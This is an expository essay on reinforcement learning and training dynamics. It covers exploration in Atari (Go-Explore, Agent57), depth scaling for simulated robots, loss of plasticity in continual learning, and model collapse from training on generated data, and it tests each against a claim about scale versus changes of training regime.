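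Ape-X's median score across the 57 games was 434% of the human level, against 223% for Rainbow. But on *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 2,500, according to HyperAI's *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, a compilation of published results. The same list gives 2,061 for R2D2, a successor that adds a memory of recent events to the network. Kapturowski et al. report in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that R2D2 exceeded human-level performance on 52 of the 57 games, so its weakness on this game was unusual.

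### Going back before exploring

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) attributes poor exploration to two failures. In detachment, an agent loses track of a promising area before fully exploring it. In derailment, the random actions meant for exploration knock the agent off course on its way to the edge of known territory.

Ape-X's settings show how derailment works. Each copy has a fixed probability of acting at random, from 0.4 for the most random copy to about 0.0007 for the least. Suppose the edge lies 200 decisions away and every decision matters. The most random copy would reach it about once in 10⁴¹ attempts. The least random would reach it 88% of the time, but would then try something random only about once in 1,500 decisions. Copies in between reach the edge less often than the least random copy but explore more once there, which may be why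 Ape-X got as far as it did.

Go-Explore, the algorithm that Ecoffet and colleagues propose, keeps an archive of places it has reached and separates returning from exploring:

1. It picks a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely visited. The weight is 1/√(C+1), where C counts earlier rounds that passed through the place, so one with C = 99 is a tenth as likely to come up as one with C = 0.
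2. It returns there by restoring a saved copy of the game's internal state.
3. It explores for 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats similar images as the same "cell". It adds new cells to the archive, and replaces the stored route to an old cell if the new route scores higher or is shorter.

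The result is a set of fixed action sequences, which would fail if the game changed slightly. A second phase therefore trains a neural network on the best sequences, in a version of the game that sometimes repeats the player's last action unexpectedly. The final agent averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under the same conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues also defined cells by hand, using the room, the player's position, the level and the keys held. With these cells, the average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. By then the standard time limit on each game was limiting the score, and without it one agent often scored more than 40 million.

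### Whether scale failed

At about the same time, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, took a more general approach, with no archive of places and no resets. Agent57 trains a family of 32 strategies, each maximising

r = rₑ + βrᵢ,

where rₑ is the game's own reward, rᵢ is a bonus for situations that are new within the current game or across training, and β sets how much the strategy values novelty. A separate controller learns which strategies to use at each stage. With a single set of settings, Agent57 beat the average human on all 57 games and scored 9,352 on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

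The table compares frame counts with scores. The counts for Go-Explore with resets include frames from the ten exploration runs that supply each agent's training examples. Agent57's count is the length of its full run, as listed in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022).

| Method | Frames (billions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | 22.8 | 2,500 |
| Agent57 | up to 90 | 9,352 |
| Go-Explore, screen images, resets | 30 | 43,791 |
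| Go-Explore, hand-defined cells, resets | 20 | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore, hand-defined cells, no resets | 12 | 97,728 |

The Go-Explore agents faced the harder test, since Agent57 played without unexpected action repeats. Methods with new sources of training experience or new objectives got much further on a similar number of frames, which looks like strong support for Khanh and Hoa. But the rows differ in many ways at once, and three questions need separate answers.

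The large runs relied almost entirely on one kind of exploration, which was acting at random. Ape-X's copies differed in how often they did this, but none remembered where it had been or received a reward for novelty. Adding copies meant more attempts of the same kind, though this sometimes helped. When Horgan and colleagues raised the number of copies from 8 to 256 on six games, scores improved consistently, although the network, the update rule and the rate of training stayed the same. They suspect that more varied exploration helped the agent escape local optima. Refreshing the replay memory faster does not fully explain the improvement, because 32 copies that stored each experience eight times did worse than 256 copies.

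The experiments with Agent57 better isolate the effect of the objective. Three versions of R2D2 without a novelty bonus scored 567, 1,665 and 3,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agent57 and three variants, all with the bonus, scored between 7,620 and 11,540. The agents differ in other details, and scores varied widely between runs, but all the agents with the bonus, and none without it, averaged above the human level.

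Resetting the game accounted for a great deal of Go-Explore's score on Montezuma's Revenge, but the version without resets still scored 97,728 points, eight times the earlier record. That is about an eighteenth of what hand-defined cells achieved with resets. Without resets, a neural network learns to travel back to a chosen cell by playing, which uses up frames and can fail. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only with hand-defined cells, so their results do not show how well the archive would work with neither resets nor hand-defined cells.

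A robotics experiment in the same paper has a stricter control. A simulated arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for success. Ordinary reinforcement learning found no reward in a billion frames. With a novelty bonus based on the same hand-defined cells as Go-Explore, it still found none in two billion. Go-Explore, which could reset the simulator, spent 20 million frames exploring, and after further training it succeeded in 198 of 200 runs. The novelty bonus was also a change of regime under the classification set out earlier, so changing the regime does not guarantee success. In most runs with the bonus, the arm discovered how to grasp the object but seldom did it again, which is what derailment would produce.

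Agent57 reached the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* but still scored below Go-Explore. On *Pitfall!*, Agent57 scored higher than Go-Explore when Go-Explore had only screen images (18,756 against 6,954), although Agent57 again had the easier test.

Agent57's progress over time is also the best evidence against a strict reading of Khanh and Hoa. It passed the human level on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames. The other six, including *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall!*, took longer, and *Skiing* took 78 billion frames. The objective and update rule stayed the same throughout, and the controller that shifted between strategies was part of the system from the start. An observer who stopped the run at 5 billion frames could easily have mistaken the plateau for a permanent limit.

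Better methods can also reduce the need for scale. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* introduces MEME, an agent that scored 83,683 on the game *Alien* after a billion frames, where the average human scores 7,128. Agent57 scored 3,094 after the same number of frames and reached 252,890 after 90 billion.

### Archives in programs that rewrite themselves

Some recent coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software, improve their own code using an archive of earlier versions. The best known is the system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which starts with one agent that modifies itself to produce new versions. A new version enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent. Later rounds choose parents from the archive, so a weak version may still lead to a strong one. In Khanh and Hoa's terms, this is a looser acceptance rule,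 but people wrote it, and the system cannot change how it maintains the archive or selects parents.

Its successors change different parts of the design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages of agents, an approach closer to judging a full trajectory than a single step. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets a system rewrite the part of itself that proposes modifications, which its predecessor could not do.

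*Hyperagents* also tests one version without the archive of earlier agents and another in which the part that proposes modifications stays fixed. These comparisons can separate the effect of the archive from the effect of self-modification. A test of Khanh and Hoa's claim would also need to run the version without the archive for much longer, since in the hard maze the old rule could match novelty search with about 75 times as much compute.

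## Very deep networks for simulated robots

The Atari agents differed from one another in many ways at once. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, ran a cleaner test on simulated robots. They varied the depth of the neural networks (the number of layers) and repeated the experiment with several training methods. Under one standard family of methods, extra layers either didn't help or made performance worse. Under another method, extra layers allowed a humanoid that could previously only fall towards its target to learn to walk, and with still more layers it learned to vault a wall.

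### Two ways to learn to reach a goal

The robots are a four-legged "ant", a humanoid and an arm. At the start of each attempt the program receives a goal, such as a point on the far side of a maze or a spot to which the arm must push a cube. It then has 1,000 time steps, and its score is the number of steps it spends close to the goal. It gets no demonstrations and no credit for partial progress.

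The main methods train two networks. An actor chooses the movements, and a critic estimates how promising a movement is. Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the critic on its own later estimates. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, where its next action would be a′. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

(Q(s, a) − [r + γQ(s′, a′)])²,

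where Q is the critic's estimate of all future reward and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the target, and the critic's own estimate is inside it. If γ is 0.99 and the critic overrates the next state by 10 points, the target is 9.9 points too high, and training pulls the earlier estimate towards the mistake. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, explain that such errors compound over many updates and that larger critics can make the instability worse.

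Contrastive RL gives the critic a matching exercise instead. Training draws a batch of 512 moments from past attempts. Each moment i supplies a state sᵢ, an action aᵢ and a goal gᵢ, which is a state that the same attempt reached later. The critic has to pick out gᵢ from among the goals that belong to other attempts. One network, φ, turns the state and action into a list of 64 numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for the goal. The score for a pair is higher the closer the two lists are:

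f(s, a, g) = −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.

(Wang and colleagues print this without the minus sign, but training would then push matching pairs apart.) The loss is

L = −Σᵢ log( exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ).

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the right goal. If three candidates are at distances 1, 3 and 4 and the nearest is correct, that probability is 84% and the loss is 0.17. If all three were equally far away, the probability would be a third and the loss 1.10. The actor then learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it is given.

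The targets in this loss don't depend on the critic's earlier predictions. Every attempt also reaches some state, so the critic has correct answers to learn from even if the robot has never reached its assigned goal. An agent starting *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, has no rewards to learn from. In the terms set out earlier, switching from TD learning to contrastive RL is a change of regime because it changes the objective, while adding layers is a change of scale.

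### What extra layers did

Wang and colleagues tested three TD methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC) rewards the actor for keeping its behaviour varied as well as for reaching goals. The other two, SAC+HER and TD3+HER, add hindsight experience replay, which treats the place an attempt reached as if it had been the goal all along. All three stopped improving at four layers, and deeper networks performed the same or worse. Contrastive RL learns from failed attempts, but so do the two methods with hindsight replay, so this ability cannot by itself explain why only contrastive RL gained from depth.

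Contrastive RL improved on all ten tasks when the networks grew from 4 layers to 64. The table gives the average number of steps near the goal, out of 1,000, for seven of them.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes a cube (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11 | 286 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
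| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2 to 50 times. The absolute scores are more informative than these ratios, which depend heavily on how close to zero the shallow network scored. In the humanoid's big maze, the ratio is about a thousand, but the deep network still spends only 6% of its time at the goal.

Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. On open ground, the 4-layer humanoid collapsed or threw itself at the target, while the 16-layer one walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the 64-layer humanoid struggled and fell, but the 256-layer one vaulted the wall or sat on it and wormed its way over. Performance there kept rising up to 1,024 layers. These are qualitative gains in the sense used here, and they came without any change to the objective,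 update rule or source of experience. Results up to 32 layers in the U-shaped maze would have given little reason to expect them.

Adding depth also helped more than adding width. In all three environments where Wang and colleagues compared the two, going from 4 layers to 8 beat widening a 4-layer network from 256 neurons per layer to 2,048. Larger batches helped deep networks but made little difference to shallow ones. Someone who had tried only wider networks or bigger batches could reasonably have concluded that contrastive RL could not improve much further.

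The comparison with TD learning is less one-sided than the scaling curves suggest, because shallow SAC does well on the humanoid. The 64-layer contrastive agent never clearly beat SAC in the two humanoid mazes, and on open ground it took 6.4 hours of training to pass the score SAC reached in under half an hour. A method that doesn't improve with depth can still be the better choice for a given training time.

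### Better data or a better learner

A deeper network might do better because it can represent a more complicated critic, or because it explores more and so collects better data. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training three networks at once. A "collector" controls the robot and stores its experience in a shared memory. A deep learner and a shallow learner train from that memory and add nothing to it, so any difference in their performance must come from their capacity.

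With a deep collector, such as one with 32 layers, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments tested. With a 4-layer collector, both learners did badly because the memory covered too little of what the robot could do. Enlarging only the learner would therefore have suggested that scale doesn't help, but enlarging the whole agent did help. Under the classification set out earlier, the deep collector's wider exploration counts as an effect of scale.

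In the ant's U4 maze, the robot has to start by moving away from the goal. The 4-layer critic rates positions roughly by their straight-line distance to the goal and ignores the wall in between, much like the distance score in Lehman and Stanley's maze. The 64-layer critic's ratings follow the actual route. Here the larger network learned a better score from the same loss.

Deeper networks also combined short journeys into longer ones. Wang and colleagues trained the ant only on goals up to 3 units away and tested it on goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goal, at 4 units, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

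### What the gains depended on

Depth helped only in networks with particular components. Residual connections add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block has to learn only a correction. Layer normalisation keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, and performance fell sharply without it. The networks also use Swish, a smooth function, in place of the common ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input. Scaling was much less effective with ReLU. Even with these three engineering repairs, the actor's loss exploded early in training at 1,024 layers, so Wang and colleagues kept the actor at 512 layers.

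The gains did not carry over to offline training, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Performance dropped drastically between 4 and 64 layers in two of three offline environments and rose slightly in the third. The lack of exploration may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the deep learner in the collector experiment also trained on data that another network had gathered. All the evidence comes from simulation, and deeper networks took much longer to train. Training the humanoid took 1.5 hours with 4 layers and 11 hours with 64, while training in the U-shaped maze took 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

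Later work achieved some of the same improvement with less compute. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) trains the contrastive critic on sequences of three actions instead of single actions. On the ant's hardest maze, a 2-layer network trained this way performed about as well as an ordinary 16-layer one, and the advantage persisted as both grew deeper. *ANCRe* (2026) reports that standard residual networks underuse their extra layers on such tasks, and that learning which layers to connect makes added depth more efficient.

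The choice of objective still limits what depth can achieve. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to predict when the robot will first reach its goal. As the humanoid's networks grew from 4 layers to 32, the share of attempts that touched the goal rose from under 40% to 100%. The time it spent there was negligible at every depth, because it lunged at the target and fell over. Once the objective required it to match the goal for 32 consecutive steps, it learned to slow down and stay, and both measures improved with depth. The earlier result resembles the pattern that Khanh and Hoa predict, but the humanoid was not in a Pareto trap, because lunging was the best solution to its original objective of minimising arrival time.

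In the same study, the 32-layer agent with the revised objective clearly outperformed contrastive RL of up to 64 layers in 7 of 12 environments. When the researchers quadrupled the size of the ant's big maze and gave both methods a billion steps of experience, contrastive RL succeeded in fewer than 30% of attempts and the new method in more than 80%. Contrastive RL therefore scales well beyond four layers but may have limits on long journeys.

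### Whether temporal-difference methods now scale

Researchers had begun to enlarge TD critics before the 1,000-layer study, mostly by making them wider. Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, trained more than 15,000 agents to find out what makes a larger critic work. On difficult tasks with a simulated dog, a plain critic's average TD error reached 60 million. With a critic that used layer normalisation and residual blocks, the same algorithm kept the error at 0.38 and earned more than four times the reward. Gains from enlarging the critic flattened at around 5 million parameters, and enlarging the actor did not help.

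Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *SimBa* that ordinary SAC gets worse as its networks grow from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters, while the same algorithm with normalised inputs, residual blocks and layer normalisation keeps improving. SimBa's successor, introduced in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps weights and internal signals at a fixed length for greater stability. By then researchers generally favoured width over depth, and *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varied only width because earlier studies had found it more useful in TD learning.

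Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of depth in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first reproduced the failure on Atari games, where three TD methods deteriorated as their networks grew. In deep networks, the gradients used to update each layer shrank almost to nothing, and more neurons became inactive, a symptom of the loss of plasticity that the next section covers. They then tried two remedies. One sends the processed image directly to every later layer. The other replaces the usual optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, with Kron, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. Either remedy alone kept their main TD agent trainable at every size they tested.

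SimBa also benefited from Kron. Its performance on four hard dog and humanoid tasks collapsed as the networks grew with the default optimiser, but improved with both depth and width with Kron. A new optimiser changes the update rule, so it counts as a change of regime here. The direct connections do not count as one, and they worked without any change to the TD objective. So at least on Atari, the barrier to depth was partly an engineering fault, and Wang and colleagues' result with TD methods does not show that a system that learns from its own estimates cannot use deep networks.

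The two remedies of Creus Castanyer and colleagues also helped in offline learning. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reports that basic TD learning solves none of the five tasks in a giant maze for the humanoid. With both remedies, several methods that had largely failed in that maze became nearly optimal.

Other results are less encouraging. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds severe degradation in most of the dense TD critics at 33 million and 139 million parameters. Its best scaling came from keeping only some connections active and changing which ones during training. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026), deepening a U-shaped critic from two to three layers on each side brought almost no improvement.

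Kim and colleagues trained a moderately deeper network in simulation and tested it on a real robot. Their version of SAC has 6 layers and 2.5 million parameters, against 2 or 3 layers in standard versions, and it limits the size of weights, signals and gradients. Adding depth made it learn faster. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot could climb stairs after about 4 hours of simulated training, compared with nearly 20 hours using PPO, a popular method that discards old experience.

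TD methods have therefore begun to benefit from depth, but over a much smaller range than contrastive RL. The largest networks in the main Atari experiments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues have five residual blocks, and none of these TD studies reports sudden new behaviours like the humanoid's vault. Another way to add depth is to repeat a computation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes floq, a critic that starts from a random guess and refines it in steps, and reports that more steps consistently improve results on hard offline tasks. Testing whether the TD objective itself limits the gains from depth would require training repaired TD networks of 64 layers or more on the goal-reaching tasks that Wang and colleagues used.

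## Training that makes a network worse

Extra layers sometimes harmed the TD critics, and extra training can harm a network even if its size stays fixed. Researchers have documented two forms of this. In loss of plasticity, a network that trains for long enough can lose the ability to learn anything new. In model collapse, quality can fall from one generation of models to the next when each trains on the previous one's output.

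### Losing the ability to learn

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network learns to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It trains on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and is tested on 200 others before the next pair is introduced. The network keeps its weights between tasks, except in the output layer, which is reset. The tasks don't get harder, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning. This differs from forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks.

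The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The decline happened at every size of weight adjustment tested, though the size affected when it began.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they compared it with a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was better at first, but fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate by the end.

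Training can make a network worse even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated ant to walk on ground with constant friction. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The training data still changed as the ant's behaviour changed, so the network had to keep adapting.

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues used a cheaper problem, recognising handwritten digits with the pixels in a new random order for each of 800 tasks. Three things changed as learning declined. Some units died. A ReLU unit whose input is negative for every example receives no gradient, so its weights stop changing. At one step size, up to 25% of units died this way. The weights also grew, which tends to slow gradient descent. And the units in each layer became redundant, as a measure called effective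 rank shows:

erank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

Here pₖ is the relative strength of the k-th independent pattern in the layer's activity. A layer with four equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 4. If one pattern had 97% of the strength and the other three had 1% each, the effective rank would be about 1.2, which leaves the network little variety to use in learning the next task.

These changes only partly explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, made the problem worse but left all three measures about the same.

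### Replacing idle units

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds one step to ordinary training. It keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes to the next layer:

uᵢ ← 0.99uᵢ + 0.01 |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|,

where hᵢ is the unit's output and wᵢₖ are its outgoing weights. From time to time the algorithm replaces the lowest-scoring unit in a layer. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, and the algorithm cannot replace it again until it has had time to become useful. Replacements are rare. In the 100-class experiment the last layer had 512 units and lost about one every 200 updates.

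This removed the 5% gap in that experiment. On the image pairs, continual backpropagation outperformed every other method and showed no sign of decline over 5,000 tasks. It also kept the ant improving for all 50 million steps when combined with a small penalty on large weights. The penalty alone worked well on the image pairs, but it shrank the weights of the ant's network so much that the ant could not commit to good behaviour.

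Both remedies are regime changes under the classification set out earlier, because a weight penalty alters the objective and replacing units alters the update rule. Longer training under the old rule was harmful, while the new rule solved the problem with the same amount of training, as Khanh and Hoa would expect. However, the network was not in the kind of Pareto trap they describe, because it can escape without getting noticeably worse. The new unit has no effect on the output at first, and the unit it replaces contributed very little.

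Compute alone can also solve the problem, by training a new network from scratch on all the data, old and new. Dohare and colleagues note that this is the usual way to add substantial new data. For a large language model, each retraining may cost millions of dollars.

### Whether larger language models are protected

Dohare and colleagues also varied the width of their digit-recognition networks from 100 to 10,000 units per layer. Across 150 tasks, the narrowest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the widest lost some.

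Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. At intervals the researchers gave a copy of each model 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly it learned. At first most models learned Vietnamese faster as training went on. Eventually all of them became slower, and the larger ones did so later. The onset fits the formula

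T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to suffer. A model ten times as large can train about 6.7 times as long. In reverse, training ten times as long without losing plasticity takes a model about 16 times as large. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot solve the problem. But their formula has no upper limit, so a large enough model could get through any fixed amount of training. The catch is cost. If the compute for each token rises in proportion to the model's size, training ten times as long would take about 160 times the compute.

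The effect is also much milder than in the image networks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call it relatively small, and differences between languages often hid it until they compared only similar languages. It also occurs without switching languages. Three of the smaller models lost plasticity on a constant mixture of all eight, though the 27-million-parameter model did so more slowly. The cause is unclear. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity with no increase in nearly inactive units after the fifth cycle.

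Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied larger models in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion version and about the same as the 1.5-trillion version. Longer pretraining had made the weights more sensitive, so the same amount of adjustment destroyed more of what the model had learned. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduced the damage but also limited what the model could learn.

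Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. This fits the formula of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, which puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for 7 billion, although the second figure is an extrapolation to a model 22 times as large as any they trained. For 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 10 trillion. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer and colleagues, so the formula predicts a loss of plasticity in this widely used model. Neither study tested that model.

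Fully resetting the weights is less attractive for language models than for image networks. *FIRE* (2026), which proposes a gentler way of reinitialising weights, found that a fully reset language model did poorly in a second phase of pretraining and could not outperform the original, even though the original had lost plasticity. The gap narrowed as the first phase grew longer.

### Models that train on their own output

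Model collapse does its damage through the training data, unlike loss of plasticity, in which a network damages its own ability to learn. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then used the model to rewrite the training set by predicting each passage from the one before, and fine-tuned a new copy of the original model on the result. They repeated this for nine generations.

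Shumailov and colleagues measured their models by perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They report a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means a rise from 20 to 28, although they also give 34 as the average for the model tuned on real text. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

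Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with remarks on church architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Repetition was not the whole cause of the decline, because the later models did even worse when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases.

Some information would be lost even if every model copied its training data perfectly. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of real text, and each generation trains on a million words. There is a 37% chance that the word will not appear in the next dataset, and a perfect copy of that dataset would never produce it again. Rare words disappear first, and after enough generations only one word survives. Larger datasets slow this process. Even with unlimited data, the network may be unable to represent the real distribution, and training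 may not find the best fit.

### The dispute over scale and real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. On the internet, they argue, new text piles up alongside the old. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and compared the two arrangements. (The "real" data here was itself synthetic, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories.)

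They also varied the temperature T used to sample each next token. Sampling raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favours tokens that were already likely. The table shows the loss of a 9-million-parameter model on held-out original stories (lower is better).

| Training data for each new model | Temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
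|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output only | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Latest model's output only, in growing amounts | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.18 | not given |
| Latest model's output only | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not given |
| Original data plus all output so far | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not given |

Accumulating data avoided the collapse. The loss improved slightly, from 1.82 to 1.74, but this is hard to interpret because the fourth model also trained for about four times as many steps. When each dataset replaced the last, using more synthetic text or a larger model reduced the damage a little. Over four generations, the loss rose by 0.66 for a model with 12 million parameters and by 0.53 for one with 126 million. For image generators, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the generated faces gradually lost details such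 as glasses.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² times the first model's error. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times that of the first model, which never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times, however many generations there are.

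By the same mathematics, larger synthetic datasets could limit the error without any real data after the first generation. If each new synthetic dataset replaces the last but grows in proportion to the generation number, the error grows like the logarithm of the number of generations and reaches about 5.2 times the first model's after 100 generations. If the datasets grew with the square of the generation number, the error added at generation i would again be roughly 1/i², and the total would stay bounded, but the hundredth dataset would be 10,000 times the size of the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) derives a similar condition, that the error stays under control if the size of the t-th dataset grows as t^(1+s) for some s above zero.

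Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a gloomier conclusion by asking whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows, if a fixed share of the data is synthetic. For linear regression with plenty of data, they find that the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of input variables, n the number of examples, p the synthetic share and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. More examples shrink the first term and leave the second alone. If σ² = 1, d = 100, c² = 1 and half the data is synthetic, the error is 0.26 with 10,000 examples and still 0.25 with a million.

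They warn in their abstract that as little as 1% synthetic data can be enough to stop progress, and *Context Collapse* (2026) attributes a figure of 0.1% to them. Any fixed share of synthetic data eventually stops progress, but the error at which it does so depends on the square of the share. With the same values, 1% synthetic data leaves a minimum error of 0.0001, which matters only after about a million examples.

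Larger models don't reliably solve the problem in this analysis. Synthetic data harms models more as they grow, until they are big enough to fit every training example exactly. Beyond that point the harm shrinks but doesn't disappear. Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by training language models of 12, 18 and 24 layers only on synthetic stories. The deeper models did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion. When they mixed real and synthetic stories, the synthetic share slowed improvement. They did not observe a plateau, but they expect one at larger scales.

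Giving synthetic data less weight does not solve the problem either, because its best weight approaches zero as the amount of data grows. Repeatedly improving the synthetic data by mixing in real data restores the normal rate of progress, but in experiments this did worse than training on the real data alone.

The two groups' results are compatible because they describe different situations. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that keeping the original data prevents errors from growing without limit, but in their regression model no later generation does better than the first, so the series stagnates. Dohmatob and colleagues assume that the quality of the synthetic data stays fixed while the dataset grows. Their appendix also considers synthetic data from a model trained on real examples. In that case, c² falls as the model's training set grows, which lowers the plateau. The survey *Reviewing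 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise reports both that a small synthetic share can cause collapse and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable.

The most dependable remedy, adding real data, is a change of regime because it changes the source of training experience. It is not an escape from a Pareto trap, though, because it requires no temporary loss.

### A proposed threshold for collapse

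Truong Xuan Khanh and Truong Quynh Hoa have their own theory of model collapse. In the 2026 revision of *Entropy Collapse*, Truong and Truong describe a system by the probabilities it assigns to N options, such as the tokens in a vocabulary. In each generation the probability P(s) of option s changes to

(1−β) P(s)^α / Σ P^α + β/N,

where the sum runs over all the options. The exponent α is the strength of feedback, and β is the share of fresh data, which they assume to be spread evenly over all options. A state in which every option is equally likely is stable if α is below 1/(1−β). Above that threshold, small differences grow until a few options dominate. They call this loss of diversity entropy collapse, after the usual measure of how spread out probabilities are.

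For a model that trains on its own output, α is 1/T, where T is the sampling temperature, so the system is above the threshold when (1−β)/T is greater than 1. Truong and Truong apply this to the experiment of Shumailov and colleagues, for which they give temperatures of 0.7 to 0.9 and β of 0.05 to 0.10. They report ratios from 1.06 to 1.36 and conclude that collapse is predicted "across the entire observed parameter range". The table gives the ratios for those settings, with temperature 1 added for comparison.

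| Temperature | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The lowest ratio in their range is 1.00, at temperature 0.9 with β = 0.10. This is exactly on the threshold, where their predicted time to collapse, proportional to 1/(ratio − 1), is infinite. In their test with a small neural network, collapse began about 15% above the theoretical threshold. If the same offset applied here, no setting at temperature 0.9 would collapse. They attribute the difference to the network's 50-token vocabulary and expect the difference to be smaller in larger systems.

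It is also unclear where these settings come from. The main text of Shumailov and colleagues' paper mentions neither a temperature nor the label smoothing that Truong and Truong use for β. It describes beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step. Like a low temperature, beam search favours likely text, so feedback of this kind may well have contributed to the collapse.

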